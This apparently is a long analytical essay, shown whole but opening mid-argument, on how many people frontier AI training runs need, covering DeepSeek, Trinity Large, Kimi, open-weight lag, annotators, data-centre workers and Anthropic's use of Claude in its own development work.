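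V4 was a bigger project than V3, which may explain the extra people. It consists of two models, the larger of which has 1.6 trillion parameters. Going by active parameters and tokens, pretraining the larger model took about three times as much computation as V3, while the number of engineers rose by 80 per cent. Post-training also changed, with DeepSeek first training separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics, programming and carrying out tasks with tools, and then distilling them all into one. Different groups can work on different specialists, so this work is easy to spread over more people. DeepSeek also kept borrowing from outside researchers, who developed V4's optimiser, Muon.

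DeepSeek didn't catch up with the leaders even with a larger team. *DeepSeek-V4* puts the model three to six months behind the frontier in reasoning, and about level with open-weight rivals such as Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Thorbecke (2026), in *DeepSeek Is Running Three AI Races at Once*, reports that NIST, the American standards agency, found that V4 was about eight months behind and that the gap was growing. DeepSeek's lag only slightly weakens the case that a few hundred people are enough to stay at the frontier, because the company also had far less access to advanced chips than its American competitors. Outsiders can't tell whether another 300 engineers would have helped more than another 20,000 chips.

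In June 2026 DeepSeek itself announced that it would at least double the staff of every department, according to AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek plans to at least double staff in all departments* (2026). In September it advertised about 150 more posts, all in engineering and none in AI research, according to Tao's *DeepSeek to hire 150 engineers as AI race shifts to systems, applications* (2026). Some of the new engineers were to work on online services and the machines where AI agents run, and others on the company's research platform and data. Tianyi Cui, who leads one of the teams, explained that everything in computing gets much more complicated as it grows, citing training tasks, machines and users. By late October the company was expanding quickly and presenting its growth plans to investors, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly ramps up hiring as it maps out new growth plans* (2026).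 Much of this hiring is for products, which fits the view that large staffs mostly do things other than train models. But DeepSeek would have had little reason to double its research departments too if it thought 150 engineers were plenty for the training itself.

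## Teams smaller than DeepSeek's and how close they come to the frontier

Arcee AI, an American start-up, released the open-weight model Trinity Large in late January 2026. The technical report, which followed in February, credits about a third as many people as DeepSeek did for V3. Two other companies handled the data and the machines, and the model was well behind the frontier. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, has come much closer, but its contributor lists are now longer than DeepSeek's.

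### Trinity Large

*Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) credits 66 people at three companies. Of these, 29 are from Arcee, 30 from DatologyAI, which prepared the training data, and seven from Prime Intellect, which managed the cluster. Thirteen of Arcee's 29 are listed only as additional contributors, without roles, so some of them may not be engineers.

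Trinity Large has 400 billion parameters and uses 13 billion of them for each token. The team pretrained it on 17 trillion tokens with 2,048 of Nvidia's B300 chips. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per active parameter per token, which gives about 1.3 × 10²⁴ for Trinity, or 40 per cent of the figure for DeepSeek-V3.

Outsiders supplied much of what the run needed. DatologyAI curated all the pretraining text and generated more than 8 trillion tokens of it, mostly by having models rephrase good web pages. The team trained with a modified version of TorchTitan, an open-source package, and adapted its optimiser, Muon, from another public project. The expert layers follow DeepSeek's design. Some of the post-training examples came from stronger models, presumably other companies', so Trinity also involved a little distillation.

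That left the engineers at Arcee and Prime Intellect to settle the design, get the software working on chips so new that PyTorch didn't fully support them, and keep the run stable. In the first few attempts, the load on the experts drifted out of balance until some experts collapsed and the loss stopped falling. The engineers tried several fixes, and each helped for a while. Then, because they had very little time, they made six changes at once, and the run became stable.

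One of the six did nothing at first, because a bug had set its strength to zero. The team had no time to test the others separately, so it never found out which of them mattered. A larger team might have found out and started its next run knowing more, an advantage that benchmark scores for the current model wouldn't measure. But the tests would also have needed chips, so the team was short of cluster time as well as people.

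Another of the six changes was a new way to balance the experts, which the team had tried only briefly on very small models. Because DeepSeek's method adjusts each expert's bias in equal steps, the bias can jump back and forth around the right value but never settle on it. The Trinity team made the size of the move depend on the imbalance:

vᵢ = (n̄ − nᵢ) / n̄

move = λ × tanh(κvᵢ)

Here nᵢ is the number of tokens that expert i received, and n̄ is the average over all experts. Tanh is close to its input when the input is small and levels off at 1 when it is large. The team set λ to 0.0005 and κ to 2. An expert's move is about 0.00048 if it received no tokens and about 0.00005 if it received 5 per cent fewer than average, so the moves shrink as the load evens out. The software also centres the moves on zero and averages each with earlier ones to smooth out noise. A handful of people who understood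 DeepSeek's method could improve on it without repeating the work of inventing it.

Before post-training, Trinity scored about as well as GLM-4.5, a Chinese open-weight model from 2025. After post-training, it scored 63.3 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and 24.4 per cent on problems from a 2025 mathematics competition. Six months earlier, Moonshot's Kimi K2 had scored 75.1 and 49.5 per cent on the same tests. Neither model reasoned at length, though the two companies may have run the tests differently. The leading models in early 2026 included Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which could all reason at length. Trinity was therefore probably much more than six months behind them.

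Sirovatka and colleagues call this version preliminary because they used most of their cluster time for pretraining and had little left for post-training. More people or chips might have narrowed the gap. Trinity shows that 66 people, with public methods and two capable suppliers, could pretrain a large model. Paino thought a team of five to ten could repeat GPT-4, but that team would have inherited its data and software from OpenAI.

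### Moonshot's Kimi models

*Kimi K2* (Bai, Bao and colleagues, 2025) lists 199 authors, almost exactly as many as DeepSeek listed for V3. K2 has a trillion parameters, uses 32 billion for each token and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, so its training took about nine tenths as much computation as V3's.

The lists have grown quickly since. *Kimi K2.5* (February 2026) names 325 people in alphabetical order, followed by the models K2 and K2.5. Roughly 160 of those people were also on K2's list, so about half are new. Kimi K3 came out in July 2026. Its author list, as reproduced in the references of *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), has roughly 400 names, about a quarter more than DeepSeek's list for V4.

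Moonshot doesn't say what each person did, and part of the growth in its contributor lists may come from broader crediting. The lists also aren't an exact count of staff, since at least one K2.5 contributor was at the University of Hong Kong. But the work did expand, because K2.5 needed image and video data and Moonshot built a reinforcement learning system that can run up to 100,000 agent tasks at once.

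Moonshot also came to rely less on other people's designs. For K2, it took over much of DeepSeek-V3's architecture and adapted Muon, adding a technique that kept training stable. K2.5 reused most of K2's methods for preparing text. Moonshot trained it on Nvidia's H800 chips and kept the image data in cloud providers' storage. For K3, Moonshot developed its own method for relating distant parts of a text. *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that the new design, together with better data and training methods, made scaling about 2.5 times as efficient as for K2. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active, and Moonshot concedes that it trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

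The company's best model so far, Kimi K3.1 Pro, did not need a new pretraining run. Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that it is K3 with further post-training and came out in October 2026, only three months after K3. It scored 55 on an index compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis, up from K3's 44, and ranked fourth among all models. On a test of command-line tasks, it scored 67 per cent, up from 13.

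It improved much less in science. Its score on a set of research-level physics problems rose from 23 to 25 per cent, and in Moonshot's own comparison it got 38 per cent on scientific command-line tasks, against 68 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Post-training can apparently bring a model close to the leaders within months on the tasks it targets. But the people who did this needed K3 to start from, so the headcount must also include the team that pretrained it.

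### How far behind the leaders

How long ago the leaders reached the same score is a more useful measure than a gap in points. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates this with a second Artificial Analysis index, which keeps one scale over time. It compares the date each major open-weight model's parameters became available to download with the date a publicly available closed model first scored as high.

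| Open-weight model | People credited | Days behind when the parameters came out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | about 560 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 194 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | roughly 400 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | – | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | – | 175 |

On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, while the overall leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, scored 323, a level Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier.

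The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out, which is why Kimi's lag went from 64 days to 93 in the month after its release. To judge a team, it would be better to use the date it finished the model. Moonshot had offered K3.1 Pro through its own service since 23 October, 52 days after Fable 5.1 reached that level. But Raschka notes that the closed laboratories may have had private models that good even earlier.

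Other measures put open models further behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a gap of about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks models can complete, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months for cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?* finds a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can prepare for a public test, or train on its questions by accident. Lambert argues in Interconnects AI that Chinese laboratories can keep up wherever they can build reinforcement-learning exercises that resemble the tests in the index. Three months is therefore probably near the low end of the range for Kimi.

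These estimates also weaken DeepSeek-V3 as evidence about frontier training runs, because they make it look less like a frontier model than DeepSeek's own comparisons did. Using a method much like Raschka's, *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds that V3 was almost ten months behind the frontier when it came out, the widest gap in the paper's data.

### People or computing power

Three of the five models in the table have known contributor lists, and among them, the longer the list, the shorter the lag. Three models are weak evidence, particularly since more computing power also goes with a shorter lag. Meta had far more chips for Llama 3 than DeepSeek had for its models. Trinity had a third as many people as K2 but also less than half the computation. Amazon has far more employees and chips than Moonshot, and its model is further behind, though it may have given Ergo only a small part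 of either.

Moonshot was short of chips, and chips used to serve customers can't train the next model at the same time. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that three days after announcing K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers because demand had exceeded its computing capacity.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, try to separate computing power from skill with data on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They use each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and the same rule of thumb for training computation as above. They then fit this equation:

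ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(C) + δ + ν + ε

Here y is the score, corrected for guessing, and C is the computation. The term δ captures progress shared by all developers in the period when the model came out, ν captures the developer's "secret sauce", and ε captures whatever is particular to the model. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of a right answer, which keeps predicted scores between 0 and 100 per cent.

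They estimate β at 0.79, so ten times as much computation would raise a score of 50 per cent to about 69 per cent. An advantage of ν in any of the other terms is equivalent to multiplying the computation, C, by 10^(ν/β). Microsoft's term is 1.41, which makes its models about 60 times as efficient as those of small developers. DeepSeek's is 0.28, a factor of 2.3. This is the lowest of the ten major developers, which is surprising for a company famous for efficiency, though the estimate is so imprecise that DeepSeek may have no advantage at all. Microsoft's figure may overstate its efficiency, since the formula counts only the computation for the finished model and not for any larger model it learned from.

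Across all 809 models, computation explains about 32 per cent of the differences in performance, the developer 14 per cent and shared progress about 7 per cent. The other 47 per cent is particular to each model. At the frontier, computation matters far more. Mertens and colleagues compare the best model of the first period, Llama 2 70B, with the best of the last, GPT-4.5. The score rose from 30.2 to 84.6 per cent, a gain of 2.5 on the logarithmic scale, while computation grew about 5,000-fold:

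| Source of the change | Best model, first to last period | Smallest major-developer model scoring at least 15 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Particular to the model | −1.3 | 0.0 |

Computation accounts for 77 per cent of the earlier model's performance and 88 per cent of the later one's. Below the frontier, as the last column shows, the smallest model from a major developer that could reach 15 per cent needed 50 times less computation by the end. The developers' own methods contributed about as much to this reduction as shared progress did. When small developers are included, the reduction was close to 8,000-fold. A skilled small team can therefore greatly reduce the computation a modest model needs, but it would struggle to build a leading model without a lot of chips.

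The result for the frontier depends on outsiders' estimates of how much computation closed models used. If the estimate for GPT-4.5 is ten times too high, computation's contribution falls from 2.9 to about 2.1, which is still most of the gain. Mertens and colleagues got similar results after dropping the models with estimated figures. A bigger limitation is that they left out reasoning models, whose progress owes more to post-training. When they added ten of these models, computation explained less of the progress at the frontier, though still more than any other factor. Kimi K3.1 Pro's gains came from post-training, so computation's share of progress could be quite different for 2026.

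The equation has no term for staff, which is the main problem with using it to count people. Companies that bought more chips usually also hired more engineers to keep them running and decide what to train. The developer term captures lasting differences in staff between companies, but if a company's team grew along with its runs, the resulting improvement appears as an effect of computation. GPT-4.5's run needed hundreds of people at OpenAI, but it enters the equation simply as a very large C. The study suggests that Moonshot probably couldn't catch up by hiring alone, but it can't show that a team of 20 could have made use of 5,000 times the computation.

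### Why a firm's advantage need not belong to its people

Mertens and colleagues define the developer term as any lasting difference in efficiency between developers, which includes better datasets, teacher models and engineering as well as the talent of a few exceptional researchers. Most of this stays with the company when a person leaves. An engineer who joins a rival can take knowledge of how to filter web pages, but not the filtered pages, the code or the records of failed experiments.

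The term also covers a company over two and a half years, during which its staff changed. Meta has one term for all its models, although only 52 of the 68 people credited on Llama 2 were also credited on Llama 3. Meta might have remained efficient because the right people stayed or because those who left had written good code, and the term would be the same in either case.

Models from the same company also differ too much in efficiency for a fixed group of gifted people to be the whole explanation. Among the major developers, a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th, after adjusting for the developer and the release period. Some of this spread comes from models built for purposes that MMLU-Pro doesn't test, and some presumably comes from luck.

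Individuals could still matter a lot. For example, a dataset may exist only because one researcher saw that it was worth building. Testing whether they do would require comparing a company's efficiency before and after particular people left, ideally with the same chips and data.

People also matter because a company has to keep improving to stay ahead. Shared progress made everyone's computation about 7.5 times as effective between the first and last periods, whose midpoints are about 20 months apart. At that average pace, a company that had a tenfold lead and stopped improving would lose the lead in about two years, even if it kept all its data and code.

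## Data workers and data-centre staff whom the lists leave out

A laboratory keeps its chips and data when an engineer leaves, but these also depend on people. Electricians wire the buildings, technicians repair the machines, and annotators write, label and rate examples for training. Hardly any of them appear on a contributor list. Paino's estimate of five to ten people for a repeat of GPT-4 leaves these workers out, although the repeat would rely on their work.

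### Testers and raters

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* acknowledges some of this outside help, including Microsoft's Azure business for its work on infrastructure. It also credits more than 50 outside experts, in fields such as cybersecurity and biological risk, who tried to get dangerous answers out of early versions of the model. The acknowledgements name 41 testers, one of whom, Sam Manning, is also in the main credits.

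OpenAI turned some of the testers' findings into training data, for example to teach GPT-4 to refuse requests for help in making dangerous chemicals. Few people can judge such answers, so these testers would have been hard to replace. But they were testing a model that already existed, so if they had all refused to take part, OpenAI could still have finished pretraining. It would then have had to choose between a later release and a riskier one.

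The people who rated GPT-4's answers are much less visible. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare several answers to the same request and pick the best. A second model learns to predict their choices, and engineers then train the main model to give answers that the second model scores highly. OpenAI credits the managers of this work by name, but mentions the raters only as "human labelers" and doesn't give their number. In one evaluation, they compared answers from GPT-4 and its predecessor to 5,214 requests and preferred GPT-4's 70.2 per cent of the time. That could have been the work of ten people or several hundred. (DeepSeek, by contrast, named 31 annotators in its credits for V3.)

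Training on raters' feedback changed GPT-4's behaviour much more than its knowledge. The model's average score on multiple-choice exam questions was about the same before and after. Without raters, the model would have been less useful and more willing to help with dangerous requests. In 2023, OpenAI was already using GPT-4 itself to do some of the raters' job by grading refusals against written rules, partly because vague instructions to raters had led the model to behave badly.

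### xAI's dismissals

Annotators made up most of the staff of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in September 2025, according to Business Insider's *Inside xAI's tumultuous month*. They trained its chatbot, Grok, and some worked through outside agencies. On Friday 12 September xAI dismissed at least 500 of them by email, a cut that Reuters' *Musk's xAI lays off hundreds of data annotators* (2025) also covers. On Monday the annotators' new head, Diego Pasini, told the rest that the cuts were over. A few hours later xAI dismissed more than 100 others, bringing the total to about twice the number of people OpenAI had credited on GPT-4. Membership of xAI's internal messaging system fell from over 1,500 to about 900 in less than a week.

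Most of the first 500 were generalists, who moved between projects on video, audio and writing. xAI wanted specialists in areas such as science, finance and safety, and said it would hire ten times as many. It advertised the new posts at $45 to $100 an hour, up from $35 to $65. *xAI Freezes Specialist Hiring for Grok Chatbot Amid Regulatory Pressure* (Miller, 2026) reports that the company paused this hiring in June 2026.

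The cuts didn't stop xAI from training models. It began to roll out Grok 4.1 on 1 November, seven weeks later. According to xAI, its developers used AI reasoning models to judge the new model's style, personality and helpfulness, the kind of judgement that raters make. Grok 4.5 followed in July 2026. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes Musk comparing it to Anthropic's Opus models. Grok 4.6 came out in August, and GitHub (2026), which offers it to programmers, found it strong on long coding tasks.

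This is weaker evidence that xAI could do without annotators altogether. The company chose whom to dismiss and kept hundreds of others, whereas a walkout might have taken the people it needed most. Grok 4.1 may also have learned from ratings that the dismissed workers had already supplied. A company can also keep producing models after losing a group of workers even if quality suffers, and no outsider knows how good xAI's later models would have been with the old team. Pearl (2026), in *Not 'Used to Losing'*, reports that in August 2026 Musk told the staff of Cursor, a coding company that his firm SpaceX had just bought, that xAI had "fallen behind". There are many possible reasons for that, and Pearl doesn't connect it with the annotators.

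### Builders and operators at Abilene

The other large group works at the data centres. One of the biggest AI sites is in Abilene, Texas, where the developer Crusoe has been putting up eight buildings. Oracle runs the computers there for OpenAI, as part of the two companies' Stargate project.

More than 6,400 construction workers were on the site every day in September 2025, according to a fact sheet from Oracle (2025). By June 2026 there were as many as 9,000, and workers had put in nearly 20 million hours in total, Souders (2026) reports in *Facts About Construction Safety in Abilene*. That is nearly 10,000 years of full-time work at 2,000 hours a year.

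Most of that labour shouldn't count towards any single run, because the site will be used for many runs and for answering users' questions. Suppose it lasts ten years and one run uses all of it for three months. The run's share of the labour is then a fortieth, or 250 years of work. The people on GPT-4's contributor list put in about 60 to 160 years in total, if its 57 to 81 full-time equivalents worked for one to two years. So builders may well put as much labour into a frontier model as the people on its contributor list do, even without counting the workers who made the chips.

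Far fewer people stay on once the buildings are finished, though estimates differ:

- The Texas Observer puts the number of permanent jobs promised at 357.
- The Development Corporation of Abilene's *Project Radiance* (2025) gives 400 for the eight buildings.
- Oracle's fact sheet gives nearly 1,700, but this includes a nearby expansion that Microsoft has since acquired, according to Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion*.
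- Oracle more recently gave a figure of 1,000 to Hunt, McAfee and Walden (2026), in *Officials say data centers can boost local economies*.

If the figure that includes the expansion is left out, the permanent staff would be between 4 and 11 per cent of the 9,000 builders. Oracle has some reason to count generously, since the city gave the project an 85 per cent tax reduction in the hope of jobs and investment. The proportion is similar in El Paso, where Meta expects more than 4,000 builders at the peak and just over 300 permanent employees, according to Skinner (2026) in *How many jobs do data centers create?*.

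A data centre runs day and night, so only about a quarter of its staff are on duty at any time. If 1,000 people each work 40 hours a week, around 240 are there at once, or 30 per building. With a staff of 400, the figure is 12 per building. *AI Data Centers Create Local Jobs* (Pitcock, 2026) describes staff who include technicians, security guards, logistics workers and the engineers who maintain the power and cooling. An advertisement for a similar job elsewhere, *Data Center Technician 2*, lists the main duties as installing, cabling and repairing servers and network equipment, with deadlines for repairs.

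The data-centre staff at Abilene work for the cloud partner, Oracle. In 2025, Data Center Dynamics found at least 35 openings for technicians there on Oracle's job site. OpenAI's contributor list would therefore omit these staff even if it included every OpenAI employee. It would also omit Oracle's engineers, as GPT-4's list omitted Azure's.

### Who could stop a run in progress

Whether any of these groups is essential depends on when the run needs its work.

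| Group | When a run needs its work | If the whole group stopped during pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Builders | Before it starts | The run continues, but larger clusters arrive late |
| Data-centre technicians | Every day | The run slows as broken machines pile up, and may stop |
| Power and cooling engineers | Every day | The run may stop at the next serious fault |
| Cloud partner's engineers | Before and during | The run may stop if the network or storage fails |
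| Annotators | Mostly in post-training | Pretraining continues, but the finished model may be late or worse |
| Outside testers | Before release | Pretraining continues, but the release may be late or riskier |

The builders at Abilene couldn't have stopped a training run that had already begun. In September 2025 OpenAI was already using the first building while crews worked on the other seven. If every builder had walked out, the computers in the first building could have kept running, but OpenAI would have had to wait longer for a larger cluster. That expansion may have been delayed anyway. Oracle expected the seven buildings to be ready by mid-2026, but in August of that year Hunt and colleagues gave 2027 as the completion date. Their date may cover more than those seven buildings.

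Technicians are a harder case, because software can replace a broken machine with a spare but can't repair it. The Llama 3 run had about six hardware failures a day on roughly 2,000 machines. Suppose Meta had kept 40 spares, and every failure had put a machine out of use until a technician came. The spares would have run out in about a week. If only one failure in three had needed a technician, they would have lasted about three weeks. After that, engineers would have had to continue on fewer and fewer machines, if their software allowed it.

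The same run needed significant manual intervention only about once every 18 days, so it might have lasted roughly as long without technicians as without the engineers watching it. The number of spares is invented, and a site with more could keep running longer without technicians. Still, it seems wrong to treat the engineers as essential and the technicians as support staff.

Power and cooling could fail sooner, and a fault in either can shut down a whole building instead of one machine. If only a handful of people know a site's cooling system well, they could be as small a blocking group as any inside the laboratory.

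Counting these workers makes the smallest sufficient team much larger. It can't be five or ten people if the run needs a building with a dozen or more staff on every shift, and for a site like Abilene it must be at least in the hundreds. The smallest blocking group may not change at all, because if three kernel programmers can already stop a run, adding 100 technicians who could also stop it doesn't change that number.

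### Replacing one worker and replacing a group

One reply is that employers can easily replace most of these workers. Oracle is launching a paid 12-week training course for technicians that requires no degree or experience (Pitcock, *Project Jupiter*, 2026). It has also advertised a similar three-month programme at Abilene. An electrician there said, "You feel disposable" (Chow, *Broken Bones, Lawsuits, and NDAs*, 2026).

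A pretraining engineer usually takes longer to replace, as Meta's ten months of rebuilding suggest. So the reply is right about individuals, and losing a single technician hardly matters.

But an employer that can replace any one worker in 12 weeks may need longer to replace all of them. Training m people, c at a time, in courses of d weeks takes d × m/c weeks, with m/c rounded up to a whole number. A site that lost 200 technicians and could train 40 at once would need five consecutive 12-week courses, or 60 weeks, to replace them. That estimate is optimistic, because Oracle's trainees learn from mentors in working data centres, and here the mentors would have left too.

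Oracle could shorten the wait by moving technicians from other sites. It expects to hire nearly 8,000 people across four states once its new AI data centres are running. Moving staff wouldn't help if technicians at those sites had also walked out. Hiring from competitors may be difficult too, since Quartz (2026) describes persistent shortages of data-centre staff across the industry.

Electricians are an even clearer example. The Texas Tribune reports that a licence takes years of apprenticeship and that Texas has about 71,000 electricians. Abilene's data centre filled posts by outbidding local firms. Scotty Wristen, who pays his electricians $20 an hour, lost five workers to it when it offered $35. At that wage, the site can probably fill one vacancy within days, but it couldn't fill several thousand, because the local firms don't have that many workers. Texas now accepts licences from Iowa,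 Alabama and Arkansas more readily, which widens the pool but doesn't train new electricians.

Workers who are easy to replace individually can therefore be hard to replace as a group. A rich company can hire a few dozen pretraining engineers from its rivals in less than a year, but nobody can train several thousand electricians in that time. Generalist annotators are probably the easiest group to do without, since AI models can already do part of their work.

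The electricians would also find it harder to leave together. Chow describes a web of contractors and subcontractors at Abilene, so two people who do the same job there may have different employers. Chow also describes workers who have signed non-disclosure agreements.

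## Anthropic in 2026, where AI does part of the development work

AI models are taking over engineers' work as well as annotators'. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published more figures on this than any other lab, and they show that its engineers now write very little code themselves. It's harder to tell whether a training run needs fewer engineers, because Anthropic has also taken on more work and employs more than five times as many people as it did at the end of 2024.

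### Claude's share of the code

Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, according to the company's filing for its share sale. 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, also reports from the filing that engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives lower figures for earlier in the year: Claude's share was more than 80 per cent in May, and the typical engineer's daily code output in the second quarter was eight times the 2024 level.

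The May figure is the share of lines merged into Anthropic's production code that the company could trace to Claude. It is conservative, because the tracing has gaps and other programs generated some of the remaining lines. Anthropic's leaders were quoting 90 per cent or more at the time, but their figure included scripts and experimental code. If the filing also uses a broader definition, part of the jump from eight to 45 may come from the change in definition.

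People probably didn't write all of the remaining tenth either. If Claude wrote exactly 90 per cent of the code in a quarter when output per engineer was 45 times the 2024 level, the rest would be 4.5 times what an engineer produced in 2024. People don't type that much faster than they did two years ago, so either Claude's share was closer to 98 per cent or other programs generated much of the remainder.

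Anthropic says that even the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, so these figures don't mean that an engineer gets 45 times as much done. In March 2026 it polled 130 people on its research teams, and their median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's best model at the time, as without AI. Anthropic thought this estimate was somewhat high too. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and because people are bad at estimating how much AI helps them.

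### What it means for Claude to lead

In September Anthropic published a different measure in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. "Led" is the fourth level on a scale from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which lists more than sixty tasks that make up AI research.

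| Level | What the AI does | Share of Anthropic's work, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 5, autonomous | The whole task, with little or no human involvement | None |
| 4, leads | Most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves | About 26% |
| 3, collaborates | Large parts under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and joins the parts together | At least 64% |
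| 0 to 2 | Nothing, or help with parts of a task that a person drives | Less than 10% |

IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, describes how Anthropic measured AI's role in its research and development in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into categories, with 378 categories at the most detailed tier. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much of it AI did, and a separate Claude model assigned the level of AI involvement.

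Anthropic was therefore using Claude to rate its own product shortly before selling shares. Some evidence suggests that Claude can judge fairly. In another study, Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course and asked Claude models what to do next. A Claude judge that could see how the session ended preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time, so it doesn't simply side with Claude. But judging one suggestion with hindsight is easier than working out from Slack messages who did a piece of work.

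Even if the ratings are right, they don't translate directly into staff. Take a hundred people whose working time, before AI, divided in the same proportions as the table. Suppose, purely for illustration, that tasks Claude leads now take a tenth as much human time, tasks where it collaborates take half, and the rest take as long as before:

0.26 × 0.1 + 0.64 × 0.5 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.45

About 45 people could then do the work of the original hundred. Most of the saving comes from tasks where Claude only collaborates, which the headline figure of 26 per cent leaves out. Even if Claude did everything else without human help, the last tenth of the work would still take ten people. This is an example of what computer scientists call Amdahl's law, in which the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit how much the whole can speed up.

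### What agents do at each stage of a run

Writing training code is the best-documented use of AI in Anthropic's development work. Anthropic asks each model it releases to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. The faster program must still pass the same checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher takes four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns that the size of the speedup depends on how slow the starting program is, so the result does not imply that a real training run would go 52 times faster. Still, the exercise resembles some of the work of kernel programmers, who Feinberg says are badly wanted by every laboratory.

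People now have trouble reading code as fast as Claude writes it, and Anthropic calls human review a new bottleneck. The company has added an automated Claude reviewer, which it estimates would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot's website. That would help, but a training run that lasts for months would still be exposed to the bugs the reviewer misses.

Agents also run experiments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes its agents as having reached the level of a research intern by September, able to carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Anthropic went further in one study and gave agents the open problem of how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. In about a week, two researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap between the weak model's performance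 and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97 per cent in a combined 800 hours, for about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. Deciding which small-scale results will hold for larger models is a large part of the difficulty of a frontier run.

Epoch AI's list of tasks includes monitoring a run, catching problems and getting the run back on course. No laboratory seems to have published a first-hand account of agents doing this for a large pretraining run. Borgeaud expected agents to help with monitoring, but he was talking about experiments. Laboratories publish little about their runs, so agents may well be doing this already. They might not reduce the number of people needed by much, though, since ordinary software already handled nearly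 all of Llama 3's interruptions.

In the closest published case, a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and a little text about the problem. Claude tried one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging option responsible, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two or three days. Most of those jobs must have been small, and a crash is easy to test for. The agents at the Shanghai laboratory found a subtler problem, the load imbalance that the average didn't show. In both cases, people decided what to investigate.

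There is less evidence about data work. 金融界 lists processing training data among the jobs Claude now takes part in, but doesn't say how much of it Claude does. Models can clearly do the bulk work, since DatologyAI used them to rephrase trillions of tokens for Trinity Large. Laboratories haven't disclosed how far they let models decide what goes into the training mixture.

People still choose the design. At OpenAI, they set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system. METR spent part of 2026 examining Anthropic from the inside. According to Globaia's summary of the findings, AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers saw "signs of life". The division of labour is similar among programmers generally. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to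 expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions and found that people made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Claude also did more work per instruction for people who knew the subject well, so a very small team using agents would probably have to be made up of experts.

In June 2026 Anthropic still saw Claude as far behind people at choosing goals, in both engineering and research. One employee thought people were better at "seeing the bigger picture". Anthropic argues that this gap may matter less than it seems, because ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart, and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Claude is good at that kind of work. But a laboratory does only a few large pretraining runs a year, so it has few chances to correct a bad design by trial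 and error.

### More output and more staff

METR's inspection is the best check on Anthropic's own figures. It lasted 11 weeks, from August to October 2026, and included data on unreleased models and interviews with about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the result: Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. That estimate of the pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. Readers have to take a good deal on trust, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits, at Anthropic's request, most of the evidence METR found most informative.

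A doubling is large, but it is far less than 45. Some of the extra code went into work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, for instance, Claude made more than 800 fixes to one class of errors, a job the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. Anthropic also reports more new ideas and projects than it can pursue, and OpenAI's researchers are running more experiments than before.

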